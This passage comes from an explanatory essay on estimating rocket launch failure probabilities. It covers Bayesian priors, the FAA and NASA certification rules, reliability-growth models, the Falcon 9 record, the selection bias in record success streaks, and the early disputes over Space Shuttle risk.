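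Yoo and Kim built their own prior from the 5,899 orbital launches between 1957 and 2019, sorted into 240 rocket families. They calculated each family's success rate and chose the beta distribution with the same mean and spread. For the failure rate, this is Beta(0.173, 0.749), which has a mean of 19% and carries the weight of less than one flight. The weight is small because the families differ so much that the records of the others are little help in predicting any one of them. Under this prior, 24 successes give an estimated failure probability of 1 in 144.

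They then compared six priors and found that this one gave estimates closest to the families' actual success rates, with a typical error of 9 percentage points, while the two heaviest priors were off by more than 21 points. But the actual success rates are successes divided by launches, so a prior with no weight would have had no error. The comparison therefore favors light priors and cannot show which of the six best predicts the next flight. Yoo and Kim also used the same launches to build the prior and to update it, although they mention earlier work by Guikema that requires separate data for the two steps.

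Their method also gives the prior too little weight, because a family that flew once has a success rate of either 0% or 100%, so the observed rates vary more than the underlying probabilities do. A hierarchical model deals with this by assuming that every rocket type's p comes from one common distribution and estimating that distribution from all the records, with more weight on the long ones. *Intro to hierarchical models*, from a UBC statistics course, uses the example of the Delta 7925H, which had flown three times without a failure, and draws its prior from the launches of other types.

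NASA was interested in crewed rockets that had not yet flown, such as the Space Launch System. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted only the first two flights of each new vehicle since 1980, and only for developers with at least five previous successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about one in ten. They then adjusted for complexity by calculating how often each type of part had failed on these early flights. An upper-stage engine failed 2.0% of the time, for example, and a first-stage liquid engine 1.0%. Adding up the failure rates for the parts of a hypothetical rocket with two stages, five liquid engines and two solid boosters gave a failure probability of 13.4% for its first flight.

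If the imaginary rocket keeps succeeding, its estimated probability of failure, p, falls to 1 in 14 after one flight, 1 in 41 after five and 1 in 75 after ten. A beta prior with a of about 0.15 and b of about 0.95 reproduces these figures closely. Before the first launch, this prior already gives a probability of more than a third that p is below 1 in 1,000. One or two flights each of many different vehicles cannot show that so many of them are that reliable, so much of the fast fall comes from the shape of the beta curve.

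Cross and Vesely also let analysts explicitly credit a rocket with up to ten imagined flights if its design uses parts that have flown on other rockets or if the maker's checks are unusually thorough. Giving five flights' credit to the solid boosters, the upper-stage engines and most of the steering system lowers the estimated chance of failure on the first flight from 13.4% to about 9%. Full credit for everything would lower it to 1 in 75. They ask for written justification of any credit and warn that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

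### The FAA's default values

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. It needs a failure probability for every rocket, including those that have never flown, to calculate the danger from falling debris. In 2000 it proposed fixed figures of 31% for a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) replaced these with values that depend on who built the rocket and how it has performed.

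For a vehicle's first two flights, the FAA guide uses the record of comparable vehicles. Between 1980 and 2002, developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, and experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. To be careful, the FAA uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval instead of the plain ratio. The resulting failure probability is about 86% for a new developer and 40% for an experienced one.

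The FAA's raw failure rate of 28% for experienced developers is nearly three times the 10% that Cross and Vesely found, mainly because the two counted different things. Cross and Vesely treated any significant change of engine, upper stage or boosters as a new vehicle, so their list of American rockets includes nine versions of the Atlas V. The FAA counted rockets worldwide but included only 18 flights. Neither choice is wrong, but a manufacturer that can choose its comparison group can change the prior by a factor of about three using only real data.

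From the third flight, the guide estimates failure probability from the rocket's own record alone, without using data from other vehicles. For a clean record, it takes the midpoint between zero and the 80% upper bound, which is 28% after two flights and 9% after eight. It also accepts a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, described as "one hypothetical failure in two hypothetical flights", which gives 25% and 10%. After two successes, a newcomer's estimate falls from 86% to 28%, the same as an experienced developer's. Two flights are too few to justify completely ignoring who built the rocket.

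Australia's safety code avoids this jump. Yoo and Kim show that its formula for expendable rockets, (failures + 1)/(flights + 4), is the same as using a Beta(1, 3) prior, although a launch company can apply it without knowing Bayesian statistics. For reusable rockets, the 1 in the numerator is replaced by 0.32. The starting failure probabilities of 25% and 8% come from earlier launches and gradually lose influence as flights accumulate.

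In *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular opened for comment in August 2025, the FAA no longer prefers the 2005 table, because the table leaves out prior information about the vehicle and its operator. In most cases, the FAA wants operators to keep including the records of similar vehicles after a new vehicle's second flight, and it names a Bayesian update as a common way to combine those records with the new vehicle's own. An operator can give each earlier flight a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it was.

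The draft also sets conditions on what counts as similar. In its example, new vehicles from new operators failed on 19 of their first 67 flights. Splitting these flights by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new gives one group with 10 failures in 14 flights, one with 4 in 27, and one with 5 in 26. The FAA starts each group from Jeffreys' prior and compares the resulting curves. The first group's curve barely overlaps the others, so that group should have its own prior. The other two curves overlap too much to justify separating those groups.

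Two further rules limit how far a favourable prior can override a rocket's own failures. The predicted failure probability, p, should not normally be lower than the rocket's actual failure rate. And if the two most recent failures are fewer than 1/(1.5 × p) flights apart, the operator should reconsider the method. That threshold is about eight flights if p is 8%, and more than 66,000 flights if p is 1 in 100,000.

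### Shortening a test programme

A Bayesian demonstration test continues until the posterior gives a 95% chance that the rocket meets the requirement. The table shows how many failure-free flights this takes when the required reliability is 95%, and how often a rocket with a p of exactly 5% would pass.

| Prior | Flights needed | Chance that a rocket with a p of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (the exact confidence bound) | 59 | 5% |
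| Uniform | 58 | 5% |
| Jeffreys' | 38 | 14% |
| Beta(1, 24) | 35 | 17% |
| Beta(0.15, 0.95), close to Cross and Vesely's figures | 16 | 44% |
| Beta(1, 99,999) | 0 | 100% |

Sandpiper has 20 clean flights and needs 39 more under the confidence bound. With the prior that matches Cross and Vesely's estimates, it passed after 16. This shorter requirement is justified if Sandpiper is a typical product of an experienced developer, because most unreliable rockets would fail within 16 flights and most of those that didn't fail would be well above 95% reliability. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from flight to flight, although rockets tend to become more reliable as engineers find and correct faults.

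The last column shows how much protection the customer gives up with the Bayesian test. The confidence bound limits the chance of accepting any rocket with a p of 5% or more, whoever made it, while the Bayesian test limits the share of accepted rockets that are bad across the population the prior describes. That may be enough for a customer who buys many rockets from many makers. A customer who has to rely on a single rocket from an unusually careless maker has much less protection, because that rocket could still have a 44% chance of passing.

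With the same prior, a single failure roughly quadruples the number of flights required, from 16 to about 65, because it adds a whole failure to an imagined record that contained only 0.15 of one. That is still fewer than the 93 flights the confidence bound requires after one failure.

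## Why do agencies certify rockets after as few as one, three or fourteen flights?

A rocket needs 59 flights without a failure to demonstrate 95% reliability at 95% confidence. New launch companies average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years, according to figures from the research firm Quilty Space reported in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026). At three a year, 59 flights would take about twenty years. Agencies with satellites to launch instead certify a rocket after a handful of flights and inspect it closely to compensate for its short flight record.

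### NASA's certification matrix

NASA (2008) set out its rules for uncrewed missions in Policy Directive 8610.7D, *Launch Services Risk Mitigation Policy*. The directive is still in force. NASA last revalidated it in May 2023, and when NASA (2026) invited new bids for its launch services contract, it accepted only rockets it could certify under the directive.

NASA puts each payload in one of four classes, and the class determines how risky a rocket NASA will accept. A Class A payload is expensive, matters greatly to the country, should work for more than five years and has no replacement. A Class D payload is cheap and should work for less than two years, and NASA has other ways to get the same results if it is lost. *Coordinated Strategy for New Entrant Launch Vehicle Certification* (2011), by the U.S. Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy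 satellites, summarises the classes. The table gives the requirements as NASA amended them in 2012.

| Rocket's risk category | Payload classes | Successful flights | Main engineering review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (high) | D | None | Audits, hazard analysis, ground tests |
| 2 (medium) | C, D, sometimes B | 6 in a row | Limited documents |
| 2 (medium) | C, D, sometimes B | 3, at least 2 in a row | Design certification review, independent check of the maker's analyses, audits |
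| 2 (medium) | C, D, sometimes B | 1 | Review boards on subsystems, independent check of structural loads, audits |
| 3 (low) | A, B, C, D | 14 in a row | Limited documents |
| 3 (low) | A, B, C, D | 6, at least 3 in a row | Design certification review, independent check of the maker's analyses, audits |
| 3 (low) | A, B, C, D | 3, at least 2 in a row | Review boards on subsystems, independent check of the maker's analyses, audits, cause-and-effect diagram of the whole vehicle |

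A design certification review covers the test results, the qualification of hardware and software, and the launch site. On the shortest certification path in categories 2 and 3, a series of boards of NASA engineers reviews the subsystems instead.

Even on the 14-flight path, NASA does more than count flights. Each flight must carry instruments, and NASA checks that the rocket performed as predicted, for example within three standard deviations. The maker must also resolve every anomaly and failure.

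In the 2005 version of the matrix, NASA allowed the six-flight and three-flight paths to Category 3 only for rockets that had evolved from an existing family and were built by a company that already had a certified vehicle. This was a crude but sensible use of prior knowledge. NASA had dropped the condition by 2011, so a newcomer with an entirely new design can take these paths too.

### The 14-flight rule

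NASA describes 14 successes in a row as 95% demonstrated reliability at 50% confidence. A rocket with 95% reliability has a 51% chance (0.95^13) of 13 straight successes and a 49% chance (0.95^14) of 14. Fourteen is therefore the shortest run that such a rocket would fail to complete more than half the time. The same calculation gives the reliability that shorter runs demonstrate.

| Successes in a row | Demonstrated reliability at 50% confidence | Demonstrated reliability at 95% confidence | Chance that a 90% reliable rocket passes |
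|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 71% | 22% | 81% |
| 3 | 79% | 37% | 73% |
| 4 | 84% | 47% | 66% |
| 6 | 89% | 61% | 53% |
| 14 | 95% | 81% | 23% |

A rocket with 90% reliability fails twice as often as the 14-flight standard permits, but it still has a 23% chance of succeeding on 14 flights in a row. If a flight fails, the maker can start a new run, because NASA doesn't limit the total number of attempts. A rocket that stayed at 90% reliability would need an average of 34 flights to complete 14 consecutive successes.

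Some of the paths are looser than the second table suggests, because they allow for a failure. One path requires three successes but only two in a row, so a rocket can qualify despite a failure. Three successes in four flights demonstrate 61% reliability at 50% confidence, compared with 79% for three out of three. On the 14-flight path, NASA's engineers can excuse a failure if they trace it to a part that already has enough flight history. Presumably they reason that such a failure reveals little about the new design, but the customer still loses a satellite. If the failure is counted, fourteen successes and one failure demonstrate 89%, the same as six flights without a failure.

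In its notes to the matrix, NASA argues that its real confidence is "appreciably higher" than 50%, because the calculation uses only success or failure and the reviews add other information, but it doesn't say how much higher. Under the matrix, three flights with many reviews qualify a rocket for the same payloads as 14 flights with few, so NASA is in effect treating the extra reviews as worth about 11 successful flights. For the 14-flight path to reach 95% confidence, the checks that come with it would have to be worth another 45 successful flights, more than four times the largest credit that Cross and Vesely allowed a new rocket.

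### The Space Force's negotiated paths

The Air Force, which then ran military launches, adopted NASA's matrix in the 2011 joint strategy. The strategy also added a two-flight path to Category 3. A company that takes this path needs the government to accept its design at every stage, from the system requirements to the critical design review, and to accept audits of the finished vehicle. GAO's *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors, found that paths with fewer flights typically meant more government oversight.

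The company and the government agree on the number of flights for each rocket:

- **Falcon 9 v1.1: three flights.** SpaceX signed the agreement in June 2013 and flew the third of these missions in January 2014, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SpaceX Falcon 9 v1.1 Flights Deemed Successful* (2014). The technical reviews took longer, and certification came in 2015.
- **Falcon Heavy: between two and fourteen.** That was the range an Air Force spokesperson gave SpaceNews when the rocket first flew in February 2018. The number depended partly on the government's confidence in the design.
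- **Vulcan: two flights.** The U.S. Space Force's *US Space Force certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan* (2025) lists 18 subsystem design and test reviews and 114 hardware and software audits alongside them.
- **New Glenn: four flights.** Blue Origin proposed the number and the government accepted it, as Lieutenant General Philip Garrant explained in SpaceNews' *Blue Origin targets four-flight campaign* (2025). He added that certification would not follow automatically from the fourth success.

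The shortage of flights is worse for military launches. NASA can try out a new rocket on a Class D payload, but GAO found that most national security satellites were Class A, so a rocket had to reach Category 3 before it could carry them. Air Force officials thought they were unlikely to move many satellites to a lower class, partly because of the stigma of calling a mission "less critical". Commercial flights could count towards certification only if the rocket had the same configuration as the one being certified.

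### What a certificate does not claim

A certified rocket has met an agency's requirements for carrying a class of payload. Certification does not establish that the rocket is 95% reliable, even on the 14-flight path, or approve any particular launch. The U.S. Space Force calls certification the "technical baseline" for later decisions about whether a rocket is fit to fly. According to GAO, certification does not guarantee the company a contract, and a rocket has to go through certification again if its maker changes it substantially. NASA's directive does not cover crewed missions.

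Certification also doesn't guarantee that a rocket won't fail. Under NASA's rules, a rocket stays certified after a launch failure if a review board agrees with the maker about the cause and the correction.

### Vulcan and New Glenn in late 2026

A nozzle on one of Vulcan's solid rocket boosters malfunctioned during the rocket's second certification flight in October 2024. The core stage compensated, and the flight counted as a success. In March 2025 Tory Bruno, then chief executive of United Launch Alliance (ULA), blamed a manufacturing defect inside the nozzle. Spaceflight Now's *U.S. Space Force certifies ULA's Vulcan rocket* (2025) quotes him saying that a full-scale ground firing had confirmed the corrective actions. The Space Force certified Vulcan two weeks later.

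On the fourth flight, in February 2026, a booster malfunctioned in a similar way, according to *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026). The core stage compensated again, but the Space Force suspended national security launches on Vulcan. In October it moved six of those launches to SpaceX, SatNews reported in *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

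Vulcan returned to flight on 15 November with improved nozzles and lost its payload, apparently for a different reason. ULA reported in *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026) that the solid boosters had worked normally but the vehicle was too low and too slow when its stages separated. The company's preliminary explanation, according to Novelly, is that the first-stage engines did not get enough fuel. Vulcan is now grounded for the third time. Todd Harrison, a space analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, asked how long it would take for Vulcan to be "certified again" for sensitive military payloads.

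Judged only by its count of successes and failures, Vulcan's demonstrated reliability is now about what it was when the Space Force certified it. The two successes before certification demonstrated 71% reliability at 50% confidence. Four successes raised the figure to 84%, and the loss of the fifth flight reduced it to 69%.

New Glenn had two successful missions by December 2025 but is still uncertified. On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded on the pad during an engine test, days before a planned launch. Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, traced the explosion to an engine's main oxygen valve, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). The company hopes to fly again in January 2027. The explosion happened on the ground, so it does not count in the rocket's flight record, although any customer would want to consider it.

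### Inspection in place of flights

The best argument for the trade is that the known causes of the failures Guarro examined were errors in design or production, which inspectors can sometimes find before the rocket leaves the factory. Requiring six straight successes instead of three is a weaker check, because it lowers a 90% reliable rocket's chance of passing only from 73% to 53%. Flight instruments also help because they can reveal a weak part even when the mission succeeds.

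Waiting for more flights also leaves the government with fewer companies to choose from. At three launches a year, 14 flights take almost five years. When the Air Force drew up its certification guide in 2011, it had only one certified provider for its larger satellites, and prices had risen significantly.

Reviews can miss defects because reviewers look for the problems they can imagine, using documents and models that may be wrong. Inspectors who relied on the falsified test certificates for the Taurus XL's fairing joints would have found nothing wrong. Vulcan's nozzles are a more awkward case for the agencies, because engineers had identified a defect, corrected it and tested the correction on the ground, and a similar malfunction still occurred in flight a year later. Whether or not the cause was the same, the ground firing had not shown that the nozzles would work reliably in flight.

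Vulcan's November loss is weaker evidence against short certification. Even a rocket with 95% reliability has a 23% chance of at least one failure in its first five flights. A somewhat longer flight requirement wouldn't have helped. Vulcan's first four missions all reached their intended orbits, so it would also have passed New Glenn's four-flight test. It would have failed the six-in-a-row test, but that result would have taken two more years.

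For satellites, agencies can estimate the loss from a failed launch in dollars. The consultant Charles Miller told SpaceNews that a military satellite might cost $500 million or $1 billion. If reviews lower a rocket's failure probability from 10% to 5%, they save an average of $50 million per launch of a billion-dollar satellite, enough to pay for many audits. But confirming that improvement from launch results would take nearly 200 launches, so agencies have to rely mostly on engineering judgement to estimate how much their reviews are worth.

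## When do past flights count as evidence about the next one?

Every calculation so far has given each flight the same weight, whether it took place last month or ten years ago. That is reasonable if the flights are exchangeable, meaning they are similar enough that their order doesn't matter. Rolls of a die are exchangeable. If we know that 20 rolls produced one six, we learn nothing more about the die from whether the six came first or last.

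Suppose two rockets have each flown 20 times and failed once. One failed on its first flight, and the other failed on its most recent flight, last week. The exact upper bound on the failure probability is 21.6% for both, because it depends only on the number of flights and failures, not on their order. Most customers would still prefer the rocket that failed early, because its engineers have probably corrected the fault and it has since flown 19 times without trouble.

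Flights can be exchangeable even if payloads, weather and launch crews vary, as long as the next flight comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. Most Falcon launches since 2020 have carried SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites to low orbits, so the Falcon record is excellent evidence about the next Starlink launch but weaker evidence about a launch that takes a heavy satellite much higher. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts the reliability of American military launches, makes separate predictions for small, medium and heavy rockets because medium ones have historically done best.

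### How fixes and changes alter the count

In June 2015, on the Falcon 9's 19th flight, the rocket broke up on its way to the International Space Station. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) describes the likely cause, a steel strut that held a helium bottle inside the second stage's oxygen tank. The strut was certified to hold 10,000 pounds but apparently broke under about 2,000. Photographs from the rocket's construction showed no flaw. When engineers tested thousands of similar struts, several failed well below the certified load. SpaceX stopped using that type of strut and decided to pull-test every replacement before installing it.

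The 18 flights before the failure had all used the old struts successfully. The fix made the failure weaker evidence about flight 20, because it removed the apparent cause. It also made the 18 successes slightly weaker evidence, because none of them had tested the new struts.

How much a fix should count is a matter of judgement. Sandpiper, the fictional rocket, had 39 successes before it failed on flight 40. With a uniform prior, this record gives an estimated failure probability of 4.8%. The estimate falls to 2.4% if the customer is certain that the fix worked and deletes the failure, or to 3.6% if the customer counts it as half a failure. Deleting the failure is hard to justify, because a maker that deletes every failure it has fixed will always have a perfect record, however often its rockets fail. A failure is also evidence about the maker's inspections, which missed the fault and may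 have missed others.

Suppose a rocket with 100 clean flights gets a new upper-stage engine and then completes five more. For the parts that stayed the same, 105 clean flights put the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p at 2.8%. For the new engine, five flights put it at 45%. The 100 earlier flights aren't evidence about the new engine, though ground tests may give good reasons to trust it. The earlier flights may also be weaker evidence about the unchanged parts, since a new engine can shake them differently.

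Some changes make a vehicle worse. NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external tank, and more debris then struck the orbiter. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) cite a retrospective analysis that estimated that the change raised the total risk to the crew by about 80%.

Parts also age. One Falcon 9 booster, the reusable first stage, has flown 37 times. Few others have flown nearly as often, so hundreds of successes with younger boosters are weak evidence about its 38th flight. The second stage is new on every flight, so it doesn't wear out, but each one can have a manufacturing defect.

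### A formula for reliability growth

Reliability growth is the fall in failure probability as engineers find and correct faults. In 1964 J. T. Duane published a study of aircraft equipment. For each item, he divided total operating time by the number of failures so far and plotted the result against operating time on logarithmic axes. The points fell on a straight line, so the average time between failures grew as a power of the operating time.

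Everett and Dezfuli use a version of this model for rockets. The failure probability on flight number T is

p = α × T^(−β)

where α is the failure probability on the first flight and β is the speed of improvement. If β is zero, p never changes. If β is negative, the rocket is getting worse, and the model uses a slightly different formula. An engineering handbook that they quote puts β between 0.3 and 0.6 for nearly all programmes of testing and correction, with 0.3 for a barely effective one.

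Suppose a new rocket has an α of 20% and a β of 0.5. Its failure probability p is then 20% divided by the square root of T, which gives 20% on flight 1, 10% on flight 4, 5% on flight 16 and 2% on flight 100. Halving p takes four times as many flights. The first 100 flights should produce about 3.7 failures, an average of 3.7% per flight. Using that average to predict flight 101 would overstate the failure probability by almost a factor of two.

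A Bayesian estimate of p falls with each success even if the rocket is not improving. Everett and Dezfuli separate this learning from real improvement by calculating what their method would have predicted before each Falcon 9 flight. The prediction for the first flight would have been much too pessimistic because it started from a cautious prior. By the eighth flight, the run of successes would have made the prediction more optimistic than the record through flight 19 justified.

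### How quickly rockets have improved

Benjamin and colleagues looked for reliability growth in the histories of four launch systems: the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets (treated as one family), the American Atlas and Delta, and the Shuttle. They fitted a curve to the early part of each history. On these curves, the initial total probability of loss ranges from 72% for Molniya and Soyuz to 13% for the Shuttle, but in all four cases it halves after about 40 flights.

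Their explanation is that all the programmes had a policy of changing the design or operations to remove any previously unknown or underestimated danger that a flight revealed. A simple model shows why this could produce a steady rate of halving. Suppose a new rocket has ten hidden faults, each with a 1.8% chance of causing a failure on any flight. The first flight has a 17% chance of failing. If engineers permanently remove each fault after it causes a failure, about half of the faults will be gone after 39 flights, and the failure probability will have roughly halved. It will roughly halve again over the next 39 flights as engineers remove about half of the remaining faults.

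Some real faults are more likely to appear than others. The common ones appear early, which leaves the rare ones, so reliability improves quickly at first and then more slowly, as in Duane's formula. The table compares the two patterns for a rocket that starts with a failure probability of 20%.

| Flight | Power law with β = 0.5 | Halving every 40 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 5.0% | 15% |
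| 41 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 81 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 121 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 161 | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of three for a customer buying flight 16 or flight 41, and a short flight record isn't enough to determine which curve is right.

In the model with ten faults, removing five of them takes five failed flights. Engineers can find some faults without a failed flight, through analysis, ground tests or flight data that show a part close to its limit, but an uneventful success removes none. The power law lowers p with every flight, including flights from which engineers learned nothing, so it may overstate how much a rocket improves over a run of uneventful successes.

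The 40-flight figure is best treated as a rough guide. The Shuttle had only two losses, so Benjamin and colleagues based its curve on later estimates of the risk on each flight. One of those estimates puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, or about 8%, well below the 13% where the fitted curve starts. All four systems also had long careers, whereas a rocket that fails often and doesn't improve tends to lose its customers before it has flown enough to study.

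The same dropout affects averages across many rockets. The Aerospace Corporation studied more than 800 American and European launches and found that the experience of a rocket's family was one of the most important influences on the rocket's reliability. Some of that effect is improvement, but some is probably because the families still flying after 50 launches were better to begin with. Only one family of small launchers in the data had flown more than 20 times.

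American launches as a whole show no such growth. Go and colleagues found that design errors and process errors, which include mistakes in manufacturing and assembly, occurred at a roughly constant rate from 1980 to 2015. They think the likelier explanation is that makers kept updating their rockets, so later vehicles were in effect different systems from earlier ones, though purely random failures would also produce a constant rate. New rockets also keep entering service with new faults, so individual rocket families can improve while the industry's average stays the same.

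Benjamin and colleagues suggest a practical rule for when to stop allowing for undiscovered dangers. The system or an equivalent one should have flown at least 125 times, which few rockets ever do, and there should be positive evidence that the system's risk has levelled off.

### The Falcon 9's record

The Falcon 9 has flown far more than 125 times. Griessel's *How Many SpaceX Launches Have Been Completed?* (2026) counted 688 missions by early October 2026, and the total had reached 707 by the end of November. Some reports give larger totals that include other rockets, such as the Falcon Heavy, which joins three Falcon 9 first stages and has never failed.

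| Falcon 9 flights | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 18 | June 2010 to April 2015 | Main payloads all delivered, one secondary satellite lost |
| 19 | June 2015 | Broke up during ascent |
| 20 to 28 | December 2015 to August 2016 | All successful |
| Not a flight | September 2016 | Exploded on the pad before an engine test, destroying a satellite |
| 29 to 353 | January 2017 to July 2024 | All successful |
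| 354 | July 2024 | Second stage failed, leaving 20 Starlink satellites too low |
| 355 to 707 | July 2024 to November 2026 | All successful |

The 2016 explosion also began with a helium bottle inside the second stage's oxygen tank, but a strut did not cause it. Among other fixes, SpaceX returned to an earlier way of loading the helium. The successful flights before the explosion had therefore not fully tested the loading procedure used that day.

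Before the failure in July 2024, the rocket had completed 325 successful flights in a row, including a suborbital test of the crew escape system. The 95% upper bound on p was then 0.92%, or about 1 in 109. The failure on the next flight did not contradict that bound. A rocket with a p of 0.3%, well below the bound, has about a 39% chance of at least one failure in a year of 165 flights.

The current run of 353 is even longer, and alone gives a bound of 0.85%. Counting from January 2017 instead gives one failure in 679 flights and a bound of 0.70%. This bound is lower despite the failure because the record is almost twice as long. An observer who restarts the count after each failure excludes that failure, but also the many successful flights before it.

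The Falcon 9's flights are not all exchangeable, because the early rocket was less reliable than the later one. Counting the partial failure in 2012 and the explosion on the pad, it has had four losses in 708 attempts, and three of them came in the first 29. If a loss were equally likely at any point in the sequence, the chance of at least three of the four coming that early would be about 1 in 4,000. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff of 29 was chosen after looking at the record, but it is still too small for chance to be a good explanation.

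So the early failures should count for less today, but it matters where "early" ends. Starting the count in January 2017 is suspect because that date comes immediately after a loss. A design change is a better starting point. The current version, Block 5, first flew in May 2018 and has failed once in 651 flights, which gives an upper bound of 0.73% on its failure rate. Starting in January 2017 gives almost the same bound, but for a rocket with only 30 flights, moving the starting point past one failure can change the conclusion.

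### A forecast from 2015

Everett and Dezfuli made their forecast after the Falcon 9 had succeeded 18 times and then failed once. NASA was planning to send astronauts on the rocket and wanted the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. With an escape system that works 85% of the time, meeting that limit requires a launch reliability of about 99.3%.

Everett and Dezfuli's prior made every value of α equally likely and allowed β to lie between −0.5 and 1, with 0.45 most likely. They chose 0.45 partly because of values for the Shuttle (0.41), the Atlas V (0.50) and the Delta IV (0.50). Those values also came from a Bayesian calculation, so they already included a prior and are weaker support than they seem. The choice mattered because the Falcon 9's flights alone best fitted a rocket that was slowly getting worse. Everett and Dezfuli attributed the timing of the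 failure to chance, reasoning that most launch vehicles improve.

The estimated reliability of flight 20 was 93.8%. Reliability was expected to reach 95% by flight 40, with only a 6% chance of exceeding 99.3% by then. Even if the rocket never failed again, the estimate would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

By flight 129, in late 2021, the rocket had not failed in flight since the forecast. A rough interpolation between the forecast's published figures puts the chance of such a run at a little more than one in ten. The forecast was too pessimistic, though not absurdly so. The model in which the chance of failure halves every 40 flights would have done no better. If that chance was about 8% by flight 29, the model predicts three or four failures in the next hundred flights, and there were none. SpaceX may have removed faults faster than earlier makers did, or the rocket may have had fewer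 left to remove. We can't tell which from the flight record.

The flights since the forecast are a fair test because nobody chose the starting point based on later results. The Falcon 9 failed once in the 688 flights from flight 20 to flight 707, which demonstrates a reliability of 99.3% at 95% confidence, the figure needed for crews. If the explosion on the pad counts as a failure, the demonstrated reliability is 99.1%. Everett and Dezfuli were right that a few flights would not be enough to establish 99.3%, but they were probably wrong about how reliable the rocket would become.

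Later flights can also change the estimated reliability of earlier ones. Everett and Dezfuli calculated that if the rocket reached flight 129 without another failure, the same model's estimate of flight 20's reliability would rise from 93.8% to 98.1%.

### Why record streaks look better than they are

A rocket with 98% reliability has a 13% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure, if somebody chose those flights before knowing how they would turn out. People usually choose a record streak afterwards, because it is the longest one they can find.

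Suppose ten different rockets, all with 98% reliability, each fly 100 times. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is 76%. Its maker could truthfully advertise 100 successes in a row and a 95% upper bound of 3.0% on its failure probability. But the rocket is no better than the other nine, and an observer who knew about all ten would have expected one of them to have a record like this. The bound is true here because the actual failure probability is 2%. If it were 4% for all ten rockets, there would still be about a 16% chance that at least one had a perfect record, and its advertised bound would be false. A single rocket chosen in advance would have less than a 2% chance of such a record.

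A single rocket with a long career has the same opportunity, because a new streak can begin after any failure. A rocket with 98% reliability that flies 500 times will fail about ten times, but it has about an 80% chance of completing 100 successful flights in a row at some point. The Soviet Soyuz-U flew 47 times in 1979 alone and failed twice, so it had many chances to start a long streak.

The length of a streak also depends on what counts as a failure and whether every failure is included. Guinness World Records' *Most consecutive successful orbital launches by a rocket model* lists 100 successes for the Delta II between 1997 and 2018 and 92 for the Soyuz-U. Others credit the Soyuz-U with 112 in a different period, but Guinness rejects that figure because it overlooks a failure in April 1993. Guinness counts the Falcon 9's streak from January 2017 because it treats an earlier explosion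 on the pad as a failure, even though it did not happen during a launch. If only launches counted, the streak would start in December 2015.

| Streak | Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on p if the flights had been chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz-U, Guinness World Records' count | 92 | 3.2% |
| Soyuz-U, overlooking the 1993 failure | 112 | 2.6% |
| Delta II | 100 | 3.0% |
| Falcon 9 to July 2024, from January 2017 | 325 | 0.92% |
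| Falcon 9 to July 2024, from December 2015 | 334 | 0.89% |

The disagreement about the Soyuz-U changes its bound by about a fifth, and the one about the Falcon 9 has almost no effect on its bound. Selection is a larger problem for the Soyuz-U and the Delta II, because a run of about 100 successes is unsurprising for a rocket that fails 2% of the time and flies often enough.

Searching for the best streak is a much smaller problem for the Falcon 9. A rocket with 98% reliability would have about a 1% chance of achieving 325 successes in a row somewhere in 707 flights. Even allowing for that search, it is hard to believe that the Falcon 9 was failing 2% of the time during those years. Counting every flight of the current version, including the one that failed, avoids the problem altogether.

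## What could about a hundred Shuttle flights establish?

The Falcon 9 has flown often enough to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. The Space Shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years, and NASA had to judge its safety after far fewer flights. When Challenger broke apart on the 25th mission, in January 1986, people who worked on the Shuttle disagreed by a factor of a thousand about p, here the chance that a mission would lose the vehicle and its crew.

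### Estimates a thousand times apart

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from NASA's management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

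Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that rate was a little high because it included the first flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding their mistakes. He suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. He doubled these figures for the Shuttle because it had two solid rocket boosters. Even with special care, booster failures alone might destroy a Shuttle on about 1 flight in 50.

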